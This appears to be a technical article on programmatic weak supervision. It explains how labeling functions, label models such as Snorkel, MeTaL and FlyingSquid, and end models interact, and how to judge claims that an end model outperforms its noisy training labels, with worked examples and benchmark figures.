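# End models that outperform their labeling functions in programmatic weak supervision

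## Labeling functions, label models and end models

Programmatic weak supervision trains a classifier without hand-labeled data. People write short rules, called labeling functions, each of which labels some of the data and gets some of those labels wrong. A label model merges the rules' outputs into one training label per example, and a classifier, called the end model, is trained on those labels. These are the usual terms, as given in *A Survey on Programmatic Weak Supervision* (Zhang, Hsieh and colleagues, 2022). The end model is often better than the labels it learned from, and it also works on examples that no labeling function labeled.

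### Why hand labels are scarce

Neural networks often need tens of thousands to millions of labeled examples to reach their best performance (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017, *Snorkel*). Some data, such as chest X-rays and chemistry papers, must be labeled by specialists, whose time is expensive. Teams also redefine their classes midway through a project and then have to label the data again.

Two earlier lines of work tried to avoid the cost of hand labeling, the first by using databases. In relation extraction, the task of finding statements such as "this person works for that company" in text, the standard hand-labeled collections of the early 2000s held about 17,000 examples. *Distant supervision for relation extraction without labeled data* (Mintz, Bills and colleagues, 2009) replaced the human labelers with Freebase, a large public database of facts. If Freebase linked two names,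 the method treated any sentence containing both as likely evidence of that link. This method, called distant supervision, provided 1.8 million known facts for training.

It also gave them bad examples. If the database records that France contains Nantes, the sentence "Henry's Edict of Nantes helped the Protestants of France" enters the training data as evidence for a geographical relation that it hardly expresses. Mintz and colleagues relied on the volume of text to outweigh such examples, and their classifier extracted 10,000 new facts with 67.6% precision.

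In the other line of work, researchers paid amateurs to label data. In *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008) posted five language tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small paid jobs, and collected ten answers per item. The 21,690 labels cost about $26 in total. On the task of rating emotions in news headlines, the average of four amateurs' ratings agreed with the experts' ratings about as well as a single expert's did.

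When several fallible people label the same item, they may disagree, and someone has to decide whom to believe. Dawid and Skene (1979) studied this problem in patient records in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, and showed how to estimate each observer's error rate even when the patient's true answer is unavailable.

In *Data Programming*, Ratner, De Sa and colleagues (2016) treated a database lookup, a crowd worker and a hand-written text pattern as the same kind of object, a function that takes an example and returns a label or nothing. They and their collaborators had previously run such rules as a script in a fixed order, keeping the first label returned, and experts often spent weeks or more tuning the script. Data programming replaced the fixed order with a statistical model of each rule's accuracy. Unlike crowdsourcing, in which many workers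 each label a little, it uses a modest number of functions that each run over the whole dataset.

The Snorkel system followed in 2017 and was the first software to take data programming from rules to a trained classifier. In the longer journal version of *Snorkel*, Ratner, Bach and colleagues (2019) describe a workshop for biomedical researchers where the median participant wrote ten labeling functions, with a median length of two lines of code.

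### The three steps on film reviews

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) gives an example with two very crude rules for telling positive film reviews from negative ones. One labels a review positive if it contains "incredible", and the other labels a review negative if it contains "horrible".

The first step is to write and run these labeling functions. A labeling function is a rule or program that either gives an example a label or abstains, returning no label. The table shows the votes on five short reviews. The third review is from Lang and colleagues, and the others are made up for illustration.

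| Review | "Incredible" rule | "Horrible" rule | Merged label | What the end model receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "An incredible cast and a clever script." | positive | abstains | positive | the text, labeled positive |
| 2. "Horrible pacing. I was bored within minutes." | abstains | negative | negative | the text, labeled negative |
| 3. "I did not enjoy this movie at all. Watching it was an incredible burden." | positive | abstains | positive (wrong) | the text, labeled positive |
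| 4. "Horrible sets, incredible acting." | positive | negative | none (tie) | nothing |
| 5. "A warm, funny film that I will gladly watch again." | abstains | abstains | none | nothing |

Coverage is the share of examples on which at least one labeling function votes. Here, four of the five reviews are covered and review 5 is uncovered. (Lang and colleagues define coverage by the merged label instead, so they would also count the tied review 4 as uncovered.) Real coverage is often much lower. On the IMDb film reviews that Lang and colleagues used, the two words cover only about 6% of the texts. In the four applications for which Ratner and colleagues gave figures in 2016, coverage ran from 7.7% with seven labeling functions to 53.6% with 146. The functions contradicted one another on at most about 2% of examples, so most examples had either no votes or votes that agreed.

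The second step uses a label model, which is any procedure that turns the labeling functions' votes into one label or probability per example. The simplest is majority vote, which picks the label with the most votes and gives no label when there is a tie. More elaborate label models estimate how reliable each labeling function is, largely from how often the functions agree, and give the more reliable ones more weight. The way votes are counted can also change the label. Lang and colleagues count every occurrence of a word, so a review with "incredible" twice and "horrible" once is labeled positive, but the same review would be a tie under a majority vote of two labeling functions that each check for one of the words.

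The merged label is a pseudolabel, which stands in for the true label during training and may be wrong, as it is for review 3. It can be hard, such as "positive", or soft, such as "positive with probability 0.8".

In the third step, the end model trains on the pseudolabels. Its input is the example itself, here the full text of the review, without the votes or any record of which rule fired. Once trained, it therefore does not need the labeling functions and can classify review 5 as readily as review 1.

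This two-stage pipeline fits the label model first, then trains the end model on its output. Zhang and colleagues also survey joint methods, which train both models at once. The advantage of two stages is that the end model can be any standard classifier.

The method still needs some clean labels, meaning labels that people made or checked and that everyone treats as correct. Snorkel's users keep a small hand-labeled development set, which they consult while writing rules and choosing settings, and a separate test set for the final score. In one Snorkel task, finding chemical reactions in scientific abstracts, Ratner and colleagues had 65,398 unlabeled training examples, 1,292 development examples and 1,232 test examples.

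### The noise-aware loss

Soft pseudolabels need a small change to the training objective. A classifier normally learns by minimizing a loss, a number that grows as its prediction moves away from the given label. If the given label is only probably right, one can compute the loss for each possible label and average the results, weighting each by its probability. This is the noise-aware loss that Ratner and colleagues introduced with data programming. For two classes, where *p* is the label model's probability that example *x* is positive and *h*(*x*) is the end model's prediction, it is

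*p* · loss(*h*(*x*), positive) + (1 − *p*) · loss(*h*(*x*), negative),

summed over the training examples.

Suppose the label model gives review 1 a 0.8 probability of being positive. With the usual logarithmic loss, an end model that also predicts 0.8 has a loss of about 0.50. If it predicts 0.99, the loss rises to 0.93, because the one-in-five chance that the review is negative now adds much more to the loss. With a hard "positive" label, predicting 0.99 gives a loss of only 0.01, while predicting 0.8 gives 0.22. Hard labels therefore push the end model toward certainty even where the rules don't justify it.

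The same formula gives less weight to doubtful examples. For a model that initially predicts 0.5, the pull toward "positive" is proportional to *p* − 0.5, so an example with *p* = 0.95 pulls nine times as hard as one with *p* = 0.55.

However, the loss on any single example is lowest when the end model's prediction equals *p*, so disagreeing with the label model never lowers that loss, even where the label model is wrong. Any improvement over the pseudolabels must come from something other than this per-example loss.

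### Why the end model might have learned nothing

Lang and colleagues argue that a sufficiently powerful classifier should fit the pseudolabels exactly on the covered examples, including the mistakes, and do no better than guessing on the rest. They name two ways in which end models do better than this in practice. Pseudolabel correction means that the end model is more accurate than its pseudolabels on covered examples, and coverage expansion means that it predicts well on examples that no labeling function covers. In the table, calling review 3 negative would be pseudolabel correction, and calling review 5 positive would be coverage expansion.

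Correction is the more surprising of the two because the mistakes are systematic. The "incredible" rule mislabels review 3 and every other review that uses the word in that way. Collecting more reviews therefore repeats the mistake, whereas a large enough dataset would average out a few randomly flipped labels.

The original theory does not explain the end model's gain either. Ratner and colleagues proved in 2016 that, as unlabeled data grows, the end model's error falls at the same rate as it would with hand-labeled data. Their proof assumed that once the labeling functions' votes are known, an example's features provide no further information about its class. Lang and colleagues observe that if this were true, training an end model would bring no gain.

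Yet the gains do occur. One Snorkel task was to find sentences in which a chemical causes a disease. All 33 labeling functions abstained on one such sentence, "Myasthenia gravis presenting as weakness after magnesium administration," but the neural network trained on pseudolabels for other sentences classified it correctly.

Suppose the end model for the film reviews is a bag-of-words classifier, which ignores word order and adds up one learned weight for each word in the text. It can fit every pseudolabel in the table by putting a large positive weight on "incredible", a large negative weight on "horrible" and zero on everything else. With these weights, it labels review 3 positive, as the rule did, and gives review 5 a score of zero, which favors neither label. Lang and colleagues report that their bag-of-words model reproduced the rules' accuracy on covered reviews and gave every uncovered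 review the same label.

Lang and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on the same pseudolabels but with a different input. They used SentenceBERT, a neural network already trained on large amounts of other text, to turn each review into a list of numbers reflecting its meaning. The presence of one particular word is probably hard to detect from these numbers, but the general tone of a review should be easier. "I did not enjoy this movie at all" may then count against "incredible". The classifier did not reproduce the pseudolabels exactly. It did far better than guessing on uncovered reviews, but on covered ones it reliably improved on the rules only where the true label was negative.

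The training procedure matters as well as the pretrained representation. The bag-of-words model fails so completely because nothing stops it from putting all its weight on two words. L2 regularization, a common way to prevent this, penalizes the squared size of the weights. One very large weight adds more to the penalty than several small ones, so the model may do better to spread some of the weight over words that tend to appear alongside "horrible", such as "bored". A review that contains "bored" but neither trigger word would then get a negative score. Review 3 is harder to correct, because it would come out negative only if the weights on its other words together outweighed the one on "incredible".

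## How to measure whether the end model beats its labeling functions

Showing that an end model beats its labeling functions requires a baseline score for the functions. The baseline can be the best single function, a majority vote, a label model that estimates how reliable each function is, or, in relation extraction, a classifier trained by distant supervision alone. An end model can beat one of these and lose to another, so a claimed gain means little without a named baseline.

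### Baselines that disagree

Many of these tasks involve finding rare positives, and the usual score for them is F1. It combines precision, the share of examples called positive that are positive, with recall, the share of all positives that the classifier finds. If *P* is precision and *R* is recall, F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*), usually given on a scale of 0 to 100. Accuracy would be a poor guide here because, when 4% of examples are positive, a classifier that labels every example negative is 96% accurate but finds no positives.

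*WRENCH* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2021) collected 22 datasets with their labeling functions, and scored both label models and the end models trained on their output on the test data. On CDR, Snorkel's task of linking chemicals to the diseases they cause, the best end model had an F1 of 61.40. Four label models on their own scored 20.18, 50.43, 63.51 and 69.61, so the end model was 41 points better than the worst of these and 8 points worse than the best. It was also 2 points worse than the label model that supplied its training labels, the one that scored 63.51.

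That last comparison is the most direct test of the end model, because both scores start from the same votes. But it isn't enough on its own, since a badly fitted label model is easy to beat. On OntoNotes, a dataset for marking names, dates, sums of money and similar items in text, one label model scored only 5.31. BERT, a neural network pretrained on large amounts of text, scored 49.63 after training on that model's labels, but a plain majority vote of the same rules scored 58.85.

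A single rule is an awkward baseline because it usually labels so few examples. One WRENCH dataset has 73 rules for detecting spam in text messages. On average, a rule labels fewer than 1% of the messages and is correct on about 97% of those. Such a rule is hard to beat on the messages it labels but nearly useless on the rest. Finding the best rule also requires clean labels, which should come from the development set because choosing the rule on the test set would overstate its accuracy.

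Some published comparisons mix the stages of the pipeline. Zhang and colleagues give the example of COSINE, a method for training end models. The COSINE paper combines it with majority vote and compares the result with a label model called MeTaL, but does not train an end model on MeTaL's labels. Any lead for COSINE could therefore come simply from having an end model.

### What an abstention counts as

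The end model labels every example, but the labeling functions abstain on some, so whoever computes the score has to decide how to treat abstentions. For example, a test set might contain 1,000 sentences, 50 of them positive. The label model abstains on 600 sentences, including 25 of the positives. Of the other 400, it labels 25 as positive, 20 of them correctly.

| Treatment of the 600 abstentions | Precision | Recall | F1 |
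|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out of the test | 80% | 80% | 80 |
| Count them as negative | 80% | 40% | 53 |
| Flip a coin for each one (average result) | 10% | 65% | 17 |

An end model with an F1 of 60 on all 1,000 sentences would beat this label model by 7 points if abstentions count as negative, and by 43 points if they are labeled by coip flip. Leaving the abstentions out is fair only if the end model is also scored on the same 400 sentences.

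A similar choice can change the votes before they are merged. When a name-tagging rule finds no name at a word, it can be counted as abstaining or as voting "not a name". Zhang and colleagues tried both on CoNLL-03, a set of news articles with 16 rules. Majority vote scored 60.36 when, wherever at least one rule had found a name, they treated the rules that found nothing as abstaining. When they counted finding nothing as a vote, the score fell to 8.10. The rules that found nothing usually outvoted the few that found a name, so recall dropped from 62% to 4%. An end model that scored 40 would beat the second majority vote by about 32 points but lose to the first by about 20.

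### Splitting the score by coverage

A single overall score also hides where the end model gains. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) divides the examples into a covered set, on which the end model trains, and an uncovered set, and evaluates the model on both. Accuracy on the covered set, compared with that of the pseudolabels, measures what Lang and colleagues call pseudolabel correction. Accuracy on the uncovered set measures coverage expansion. If *c* is the coverage of the test set, then

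overall accuracy = *c* · (accuracy on covered examples) + (1 − *c*) · (accuracy on uncovered examples).

Suppose the labeling functions cover 40% of the test examples and the pseudolabels are right on 85% of those. The end model is right on 88% of the covered examples and 75% of the uncovered ones, so its overall accuracy is 0.4 × 88% + 0.6 × 75% = 80.2%. The pseudolabels' overall accuracy depends on how the uncovered 60% are scored.

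| Treatment of the uncovered 60% | Pseudolabels | End model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count every abstention as wrong | 34% | 80.2% | +46.2 points |
| Flip a coin | 64% | 80.2% | +16.2 points |
| Answer "negative", where 90% of them are negative | 88% | 80.2% | −7.8 points |
| Leave them out for both | 85% | 88% | +3 points |

Of the 16.2 points gained over coin flips, 15 come from the uncovered examples and only 1.2 from the covered ones, so very little of the gain comes from the end model correcting its labeling functions' mistakes. The end model loses in the third row because always answering "negative" is right on 90% of the uncovered examples, while the end model is right on 75%.

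An end model can look good overall even if it is less accurate than the pseudolabels on covered examples. If its accuracy on those examples were 80% rather than 88%, it would still be right on 77% of all examples, 13 points above the coin-flip baseline. Keeping the pseudolabels where they exist and using the end model only for the rest would then raise accuracy to 79%. This combination is also a useful baseline, at least where the rules can still run after deployment.

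The split requires running the labeling functions on the test set, since their coverage may differ from their coverage of the training data. The contributions of the two parts don't add up to the total for F1 as they do for accuracy, so it is best to report precision and recall separately for each part.

### Snorkel's four text tasks

In their 2017 evaluation of Snorkel, Ratner and colleagues scored both the label model and the end model on four relation-extraction tasks. The Chem task was to find chemical reactions in scientific abstracts, EHR was to find pain levels in specific parts of the body in clinicians' notes, and Spouses was to find married couples in news articles. The fourth task, CDR, used Snorkel's own rules and test set in this evaluation. The end model was an LSTM, a neural network that processes text word by word.

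| Task | Label model: precision / recall / F1 | End model: precision / recall / F1 | Change in F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chem | 78.6 / 21.6 / 33.8 | 87.0 / 39.2 / 54.1 | +20.3 |
| EHR | 77.1 / 72.9 / 74.9 | 80.2 / 82.6 / 81.4 | +6.5 |
| CDR | 52.3 / 30.4 / 38.5 | 38.8 / 54.3 / 45.3 | +6.8 |
| Spouses | 53.5 / 62.1 / 57.4 | 48.4 / 61.6 / 54.2 | −3.2 |

The end model did better on three tasks and worse on Spouses. That loss is easy to miss in the original paper, where the authors gave every improvement relative to distant supervision. Measured that way, Spouses is the end model's greatest success, with a lead of 38.8 points, although the label model alone had a lead of 42.0. (For EHR there was no suitable database, and the "distant supervision" baseline was an older set of text-matching patterns.)

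Ratner and colleagues wrote that the end model increased recall by 43.15% on average. This is the mean of four relative changes: +81.5%, +13.3%, +78.6% and −0.8%. The average increase is 12.7 percentage points. Ré, one of Snorkel's developers, repeats in his lecture slides *Theory & Systems for Weak Supervision* that the end model "boosts recall by 43% on average" without saying that the figure is relative, so a listener could easily take it to mean 43 percentage points.

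On CDR, the end model gained recall but precision fell from 52.3% to 38.8%, so more than six in ten of the chemical–disease links it reported were wrong. F1 still rose because it weights precision and recall equally, but a team that has to check every reported link by hand might reasonably prefer the label model.

Chem has the largest gain and the smallest base. The reported percentages fit a test set with 51 true reactions, of which the label model found 11 and the end model 20, so the 81.5% increase in recall is nine more reactions. With so few positives, the end model's recall of 39.2% has a standard error of about seven percentage points.

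These scores count the label model's abstentions as negative. Ratner and colleagues described this as giving the label model the benefit of the doubt, since most candidates in these tasks are negative. The magnesium sentence, on which all 33 CDR rules abstained, is positive, so it counts as a miss for the label model. The end model gained recall by finding the link.

It isn't clear how much of the recall gain comes from sentences like this one, because the scores do not separate covered from uncovered candidates. Some of it may come from covered positives that the label model called negative. Other evidence suggests that the end model learned more than the rules contained. In the 2019 version of the paper, Ratner and colleagues plotted precision against recall as they varied the cutoff for calling a candidate positive, and concluded that the end model generalizes to candidates with no votes.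 A label model that sees only votes must give all such candidates the same score, so it cannot pick out those more likely to be positive. Ré also lists phrases that received large weights in the end model, such as "could produce a" and "support diagnosis of", although no rule mentioned them.

The gain on CDR and the loss on Spouses both reversed in WRENCH, where the best end model lost to the best label model on CDR, as described above, but won on Spouses by 56.52 to 46.62. Among other differences between the two evaluations, WRENCH has nine labeling functions for Spouses where Snorkel had eleven, and its best end models were pretrained language models. Zhang and colleagues warn that datasets with the same name often have entirely different labeling functions.

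Access to a database may also affect the comparison. Some CDR rules look up the chemical and the disease in a database of known effects, so a label model can use the database at test time, while the end model receives only the text. In 2017, Ratner and colleagues limited this advantage by deleting half of the database's relations and testing only on candidates that were not in the remaining half.

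### The 2016 contest results

Another result, from the first paper on data programming, is easy to mistake for a gain by the end model. In 2016, Ratner and colleagues tested the method on data from the 2014 TAC-KBP Slot Filling challenge, a contest in extracting relations between people, organizations and other entities from news articles. With hand-designed features, F1 rose from 35.10 to 37.02, a score that would have won the contest. With an LSTM, F1 rose from 32.66 to 35.78.

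The baseline that the paper calls distant supervision was trained on labels from the older fixed-order script, which ran the same labeling functions. Both scores in each pair therefore come from end models with the same kind of features, and only their training labels differ. The improvement is evidence that data programming merges votes better than the script does, but it doesn't show whether either end model beat its own labels, because Ratner and colleagues gave no score for the labels.

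The rules contradicted one another on only 0.15% of the candidates, so the two methods can rarely have chosen different classes. Most of the improvement probably came from giving some labels more weight than others. The paper also reports a lead of 5.98 points over another group's LSTM system. That comparison is even weaker evidence of the end model's gain, since the two systems differ in more than their labels.

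In Snorkel's 2017 evaluation on the Spouses task, an end model trained on weighted votes scored 54.2, while one trained on an unweighted average scored 52.8. Better labels improved the end model, but it still scored below the label model, which reached 57.4.

### Checking a claimed gain

- Find the score of the label model that produced the training labels, on the same test set as the end model. If every system in the comparison is an end model, the gain is due to something else.
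- Look for majority vote as well, in case the label model was unusually bad.
- Find out how abstentions count. If a paper gives only the coverage *c* and the pseudolabels' accuracy *a* on covered examples, their accuracy with coin flips for the rest of a two-class task is *c* · *a* + (1 − *c*)/2.
- Look for separate results on covered and uncovered examples. Without them, a higher overall score is no evidence of pseudolabel correction.
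- Convert relative improvements into points, and read precision next to recall.
- Work out how many positives the test set contains. A few dozen can support a claim that the end model is better, but hardly a claim about how much better.
- Read the results for each dataset as well as the average. On WRENCH's eight tagging datasets, BERT trained on the best label model's output averaged 66.50, against 66.32 for that label model alone. Behind this near-tie are a gain of 5.1 points on CoNLL-03 and a loss of 5.7 on a biomedical dataset.
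- Compare how much tuning each side received. Zhang and colleagues tried 83 methods for classification, built from only six label models, so the best end model came from a much larger pool than the best label model. They also chose settings on labeled validation data, which means that clean labels contributed to the scores even though no model trained on them.
- Check what each side can use at test time. Rules that consult a database or a written report may beat an end model that has to work without it.

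## Combining conflicting votes into training labels

An end model learns about the classes only from its pseudolabels, so how the label model resolves conflicting votes could matter a good deal. To give the better labeling functions more weight, the label model must estimate their accuracies without any true labels.

### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Suppose three labeling functions vote on every example in a two-class task. One is right 90% of the time and the other two 60%, each is equally accurate on both classes, and they make their mistakes independently. We don't know these accuracies, but we can count how often two functions agree. Two functions agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the 90% function agrees with each 60% function on 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58% of examples, and the two 60% functions agree on 52%.

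A function's edge is twice its accuracy minus one, so a coin flip has an edge of 0 and a perfect function has an edge of 1. For any two functions, the agreement rate minus the disagreement rate equals the product of their edges. The counts above give products of 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04 for the three pairs. Multiplying the two products that involve the 90% function and dividing by the third gives the square of that function's edge, 0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04 = 0.64. Its edge is therefore 0.8, which corresponds to the correct accuracy of 90%.

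The square root could also be −0.8. Functions with accuracies of 10%, 40% and 40% would agree with one another equally often, so agreement rates alone can't distinguish a good set of functions from one in which every vote is flipped. Ratner, Hancock and colleagues (2018), in *Training Complex Models with Multi-Task Weak Supervision*, found the same ambiguity in their label model, MeTaL. For independent functions, they resolve it by assuming the functions are better than guessing on average. MeTaL fits all pairs of functions at once, except those the user has marked as dependent.

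Triplet estimators solve for the accuracies of labeling functions three at a time. The best known is FlyingSquid, a label model from 2020. They use a simple, direct formula, but it becomes unreliable when the functions are weak. In the example, the divisor is 0.04. Measured on 1,000 examples, it has a standard error of about 0.03, so it could easily come out near zero. On 100,000 examples, the error falls to 0.003. These totals include only examples on which both functions vote. Two functions that each vote independently on 1% of the data overlap on one example in 10,000, so estimating accuracies without labels can take a great deal of unlabeled data.

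### The 2016 vote model

Data programming gets its estimates by fitting a probability model to the whole table of votes. In the basic version that Ratner and colleagues described in 2016, each labeling function has two parameters. Its coverage β is the probability that it votes on an example, and its accuracy α is the probability that a vote is correct. The two classes are equally common, and once the true class is fixed, each function votes without regard to the others. The probability of seeing a true class *Y* together with a particular set of votes is then ½ times one factor per function:

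- βα if the function votes for *Y*,
- β(1 − α) if it votes for the other class,
- 1 − β if it abstains.

Since the true class is hidden, the probability of the votes alone is the sum over both possible classes. Fitting the model means choosing the values of α and β that maximize

Σ log [ P(votes on *x*, positive) + P(votes on *x*, negative) ],

where the sum runs over all unlabeled examples *x*. Ratner and colleagues do this by stochastic gradient descent, which improves the parameters in many small steps. The coverages are easy to estimate, because one can simply count votes. The accuracies come from the pattern of agreement. If a function keeps contradicting others that agree among themselves, a low accuracy explains the votes better than a high one. Dawid and Skene's method instead estimates a whole table for each observer, with the rate of every answer for every true answer.

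The fitted model turns votes into probabilities using Bayes' rule. Suppose the 90% function labels a review positive and the two 60% functions label it negative. The probability of these votes is proportional to 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 if the review is positive and 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 if it is negative. The review is therefore positive with probability 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.036) = 0.8, although the majority vote is negative.

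The same calculation is simpler in odds. A vote from a function with 90% accuracy multiplies the odds of its label by 9, and a vote from one with 60% accuracy multiplies them by 1.5. If two 60% functions vote against a 90% one, the odds are 9 / (1.5 × 1.5) = 4 to 1 in favor of the 90% function's label. It would take six 60% functions to outvote the 90% one. Coverage cancels because β and 1 − β are the same for both classes, so in this model an abstention is no evidence about the class.

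Multiplying the odds is correct only if the functions err independently. If one of the 60% functions copied the other, their two votes would count as one, with odds of 1.5 to 1, and the probability would be 0.86. Correlated functions can also distort the accuracy estimates, which does far more damage.

### The 2016 theorem and its conditions

Ratner and colleagues proved that this procedure works, under conditions, when the end model is a linear classifier trained with the logarithmic loss. Let *m* be the number of labeling functions and ε the desired precision. If the number of unlabeled examples is at least

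(356 / ε²) · log(*m* / 3ε),

then the expected squared error of the estimated accuracies, averaged over the functions, is at most ε², and the same holds for the coverages. The end model's expected loss exceeds that of the best linear classifier by at most χ + ε/(27ρ), where χ allows for imperfect training and ρ is the strength of the L2 regularization. Halving ε takes about four times as much unlabeled data but no more labeling functions. Up to logarithmic factors, this 1/ε² rule is the same as for hand-labeled data.

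The simplified theorem assumes at least 2,000 labeling functions, each voting on 30% to 50% of examples with an accuracy of 80% to 90%. The paper's appendix has a version for any number of functions, and Ratner and colleagues describe the two ranges as arbitrary but roughly in line with their experience. Their own applications did not always fit these ranges, since the seven functions that together covered 7.7% of examples must each have covered less than 30%. Snorkel's six evaluation tasks had between 11 and 102 functions.

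The theorem is useful for showing how fast errors shrink as examples are added, but its constants don't indicate how large a dataset needs to be. With 2,000 functions and ε = 0.01, the formula requires about 40 million examples. A larger ε guarantees little, because each function's accuracy is already known to lie between 80% and 90%, so a guess of 85% is never off by more than five points. In 2018, Ratner and colleagues proved that errors shrink at a similar rate for MeTaL, with a bound that also works for small numbers of sources.

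One of the 2016 theorem's three conditions is that the vote model is correct, meaning that some values of α and β give the true frequency of every combination of votes and class. If the "incredible" rule mislabels a negative review, a similar rule for "amazing" must be no more likely to mislabel that review than any other negative review, yet both could easily mislabel a sarcastic one. Each rule must also be equally accurate on both classes and vote equally often on both.

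Another condition is that the true label is independent of the features once the votes are known. For example, among film reviews on which only the "incredible" rule votes, the end model's features must not help distinguish the reviews the rule gets wrong from those it gets right. A review that also contains "I did not enjoy this movie at all" breaks the condition, because its text reveals the mistake. The 2018 theorem keeps this condition, under which the end model could not outperform an ideal label model.

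The remaining condition requires the trained classifier's noise-aware loss on new data to be within χ of the lowest that any linear classifier can reach. This loss is computed without the true labels, so the condition does not limit the rules' errors, and a learner can satisfy it while reproducing bad labels.

### Rules that vote for only one class

The first of these conditions fails for most keyword rules, even when the rules are uncorrelated. The "incredible" rule, for example, votes positive or abstains. In the 2016 model, a function that never votes negative must have α = 1, since otherwise it would sometimes vote negative on positive reviews. But α = 1 also means it never votes positive on a negative review, so a rule that votes for only one class fits the model only if it is never wrong.

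MeTaL allows a labeling function to have a different accuracy on each class. Suppose 10% of candidate sentences report a marriage, and a rule labels 30% of those sentences positive but also 3% of the others. A positive vote from this rule is ten times as likely on a true positive as on a true negative, so it raises the odds from 1:9 to 10:9, a probability of about 53%. The probability implied by a vote depends on how common the class is, so MeTaL assumes the class balance is known or estimates it separately.

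One-class rules are reportedly the kind users write most often. Modeling them properly raised the end model's accuracy by an average of 2.8 points on three tasks: classifying names, relations between names, and medical documents.

### When weighting changes the labels

Better accuracy estimates matter only if they change the merged labels. The 2017 Snorkel paper by Ratner and colleagues relates this effect to vote density, the average number of votes per example.

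At low density, few examples have two or more votes, and even fewer have conflicting votes. If every weight is positive, a weighted vote can differ from majority vote only where functions disagree. The possible gain shrinks with the square of the density, because a conflict requires a pair of votes. If the functions vote independently and equally often, and examples average 0.2 votes each, at most about 2% of examples can have conflicting votes.

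When each example gets many votes, majority vote is close to the best possible answer, provided the functions are right more than half the time on average. Ratner and colleagues give an upper bound on the gain from weighting the votes, which falls exponentially as the number of votes per example grows. If every function votes on every example and the average accuracy is 75%, the bound is 29 percentage points with ten functions and one point with 37.

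Weighting should help most at medium density, where many examples have a few conflicting votes, such as one from a 90% accurate function against two from 60% accurate functions. *WRENCH* reports a similar result for artificial labeling functions. The label models' results differed more as the functions' accuracies spread further apart, and less as the functions voted more often.

To measure the effect on real data, Ratner and colleagues define the modeling advantage as the share of examples that the weighted vote gets right and majority vote does not, minus the share for which the reverse is true. Breaking a tie correctly counts as a gain. The table gives the modeling advantage for Snorkel's tasks, along with the end model's scores when trained on an unweighted average of the votes and on Snorkel's weighted labels.

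| Task | Votes per example | Modeling advantage (points) | End model, unweighted | End model, weighted | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology | 2.3 | 7.0 | 67.0 | 72.0 | +5.0 |
| CDR | 1.8 | 4.9 | 42.0 | 45.3 | +3.3 |
| Spouses | 1.4 | 4.4 | 52.8 | 54.2 | +1.4 |
| Chem | 1.2 | 0.1 | 48.6 | 54.1 | +5.5 |
| EHR | 1.2 | 2.8 | 80.9 | 81.4 | +0.5 |
| Crowd | 20 | not given | 62.5 | 65.6 | +3.1 |

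(Radiology is the detection of abnormal chest X-rays, scored by how reliably the model ranks an abnormal image above a normal one. Crowd is the grading of tweets about the weather, scored by accuracy, with each of 102 crowd workers as a labeling function. The other scores are F1.)

The end model did better with weighted labels on all six tasks. Ratner and colleagues report an average relative gain of 5.81%, which comes to 3.1 points. Not all of the gain is due to the accuracy estimates, since Snorkel's weighted labels also account for correlations between labeling functions.

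Density alone predicts the modeling advantage poorly. Chem and EHR both have 1.2 votes per example, but weighting improved the labels by 2.8 points on EHR and hardly at all on Chem. Snorkel therefore also uses the positive and negative votes on each example to estimate how often weighting could overturn the majority or break a tie if all labeling functions had accuracies between 62% and 82%. For Chem, the estimate was at most 0.3 points, so Snorkel used majority vote and ran 1.8 times as fast.

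Yet Chem is also the task on which the end model gained most from weighted labels. Weighting barely changed which class each example received, so a real gain would have to come from the probabilities, which make some examples count more than others in training. The gain could also be due to chance, since the Chem test set has so few positives. Either way, the check predicts whether weighting will make the labels more accurate, not whether it will help the end model.

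### Majority vote in the WRENCH benchmark

Snorkel's test compared one label model with an unweighted average. WRENCH allows a broader comparison. The table gives average scores on its 14 classification datasets for majority vote and three other label models. The first row shows scores for the merged labels, and the other rows show scores for end models trained on them, using hard or soft pseudolabels, whichever did better on average. The language models ran only on the ten text datasets, so their averages are not comparable with those in the rows above.

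| What is scored | Majority vote | Data programming | MeTaL | FlyingSquid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 56.91 | 55.51 | 58.40 | 45.00 |
| Logistic regression | 69.19 | 61.88 | 68.09 | 59.25 |
| Small neural network | 70.17 | 63.51 | 68.98 | 58.69 |
| BERT | 72.79 | 67.18 | 70.26 | 51.12 |
| RoBERTa | 73.61 | 67.05 | 71.13 | 47.91 |
| BERT with COSINE | 76.75 | 70.67 | 74.70 | 64.66 |
| RoBERTa with COSINE | 78.93 | 72.79 | 76.54 | 62.17 |

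MeTaL's labels score highest, by 1.5 points. Once an end model is trained, majority vote has the highest average in every row and also beats the two label models left out of the table. One possible reason is that the score for labels alone depends partly on how a label model classifies examples with few or no votes, which matters less when an end model makes the final predictions.

These averages hide large differences between datasets, and much of majority vote's strength is that it rarely fails badly. With BERT, data programming trails majority vote by 5.6 points, entirely because of the text-message spam data, whose rules rarely vote. BERT scored 31.96 on that dataset with data programming's labels and 94.85 with majority vote's. On the other nine text datasets, data programming leads by 71.1 to 70.3. With RoBERTa and COSINE, however, majority vote stays ahead even without the spam data,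 by 77.0 to 73.7.

Majority vote supplied the labels for the best method on only one of the 14 datasets. FlyingSquid has the lowest average in every row, but it supplied them on four, sometimes with a lead of less than a tenth of a point. Zhang and colleagues conclude that no method is consistently best and suggest trying majority vote and MeTaL first, though choosing between them requires some clean labels.

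On the tagging datasets, the best label model on average used BERT's representation of each word as well as the labeling functions' votes. Its labels scored 1.9 points higher than those of majority vote. With BERT as the end model, the difference fell to 0.9 points.

Some evidence favors label models over majority vote. In 2018, Ratner and colleagues trained the same end model on labels produced by three methods. Its average accuracy over three tasks was 65.0% with majority vote, 67.7% with data programming and 71.8% with MeTaL. On relation extraction alone, MeTaL's lead over majority vote was 12.8 points. These tasks gave a label model more information than most tasks do. Some labeling sources only distinguished people from organizations, while others distinguished businesspeople from other people, and MeTaL was designed to compare votes across such levels. The end model also beat MeTaL's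 own labels, by 7.0 points on the task with 62,547 training examples but by only 1.0 on the task with 2,630.

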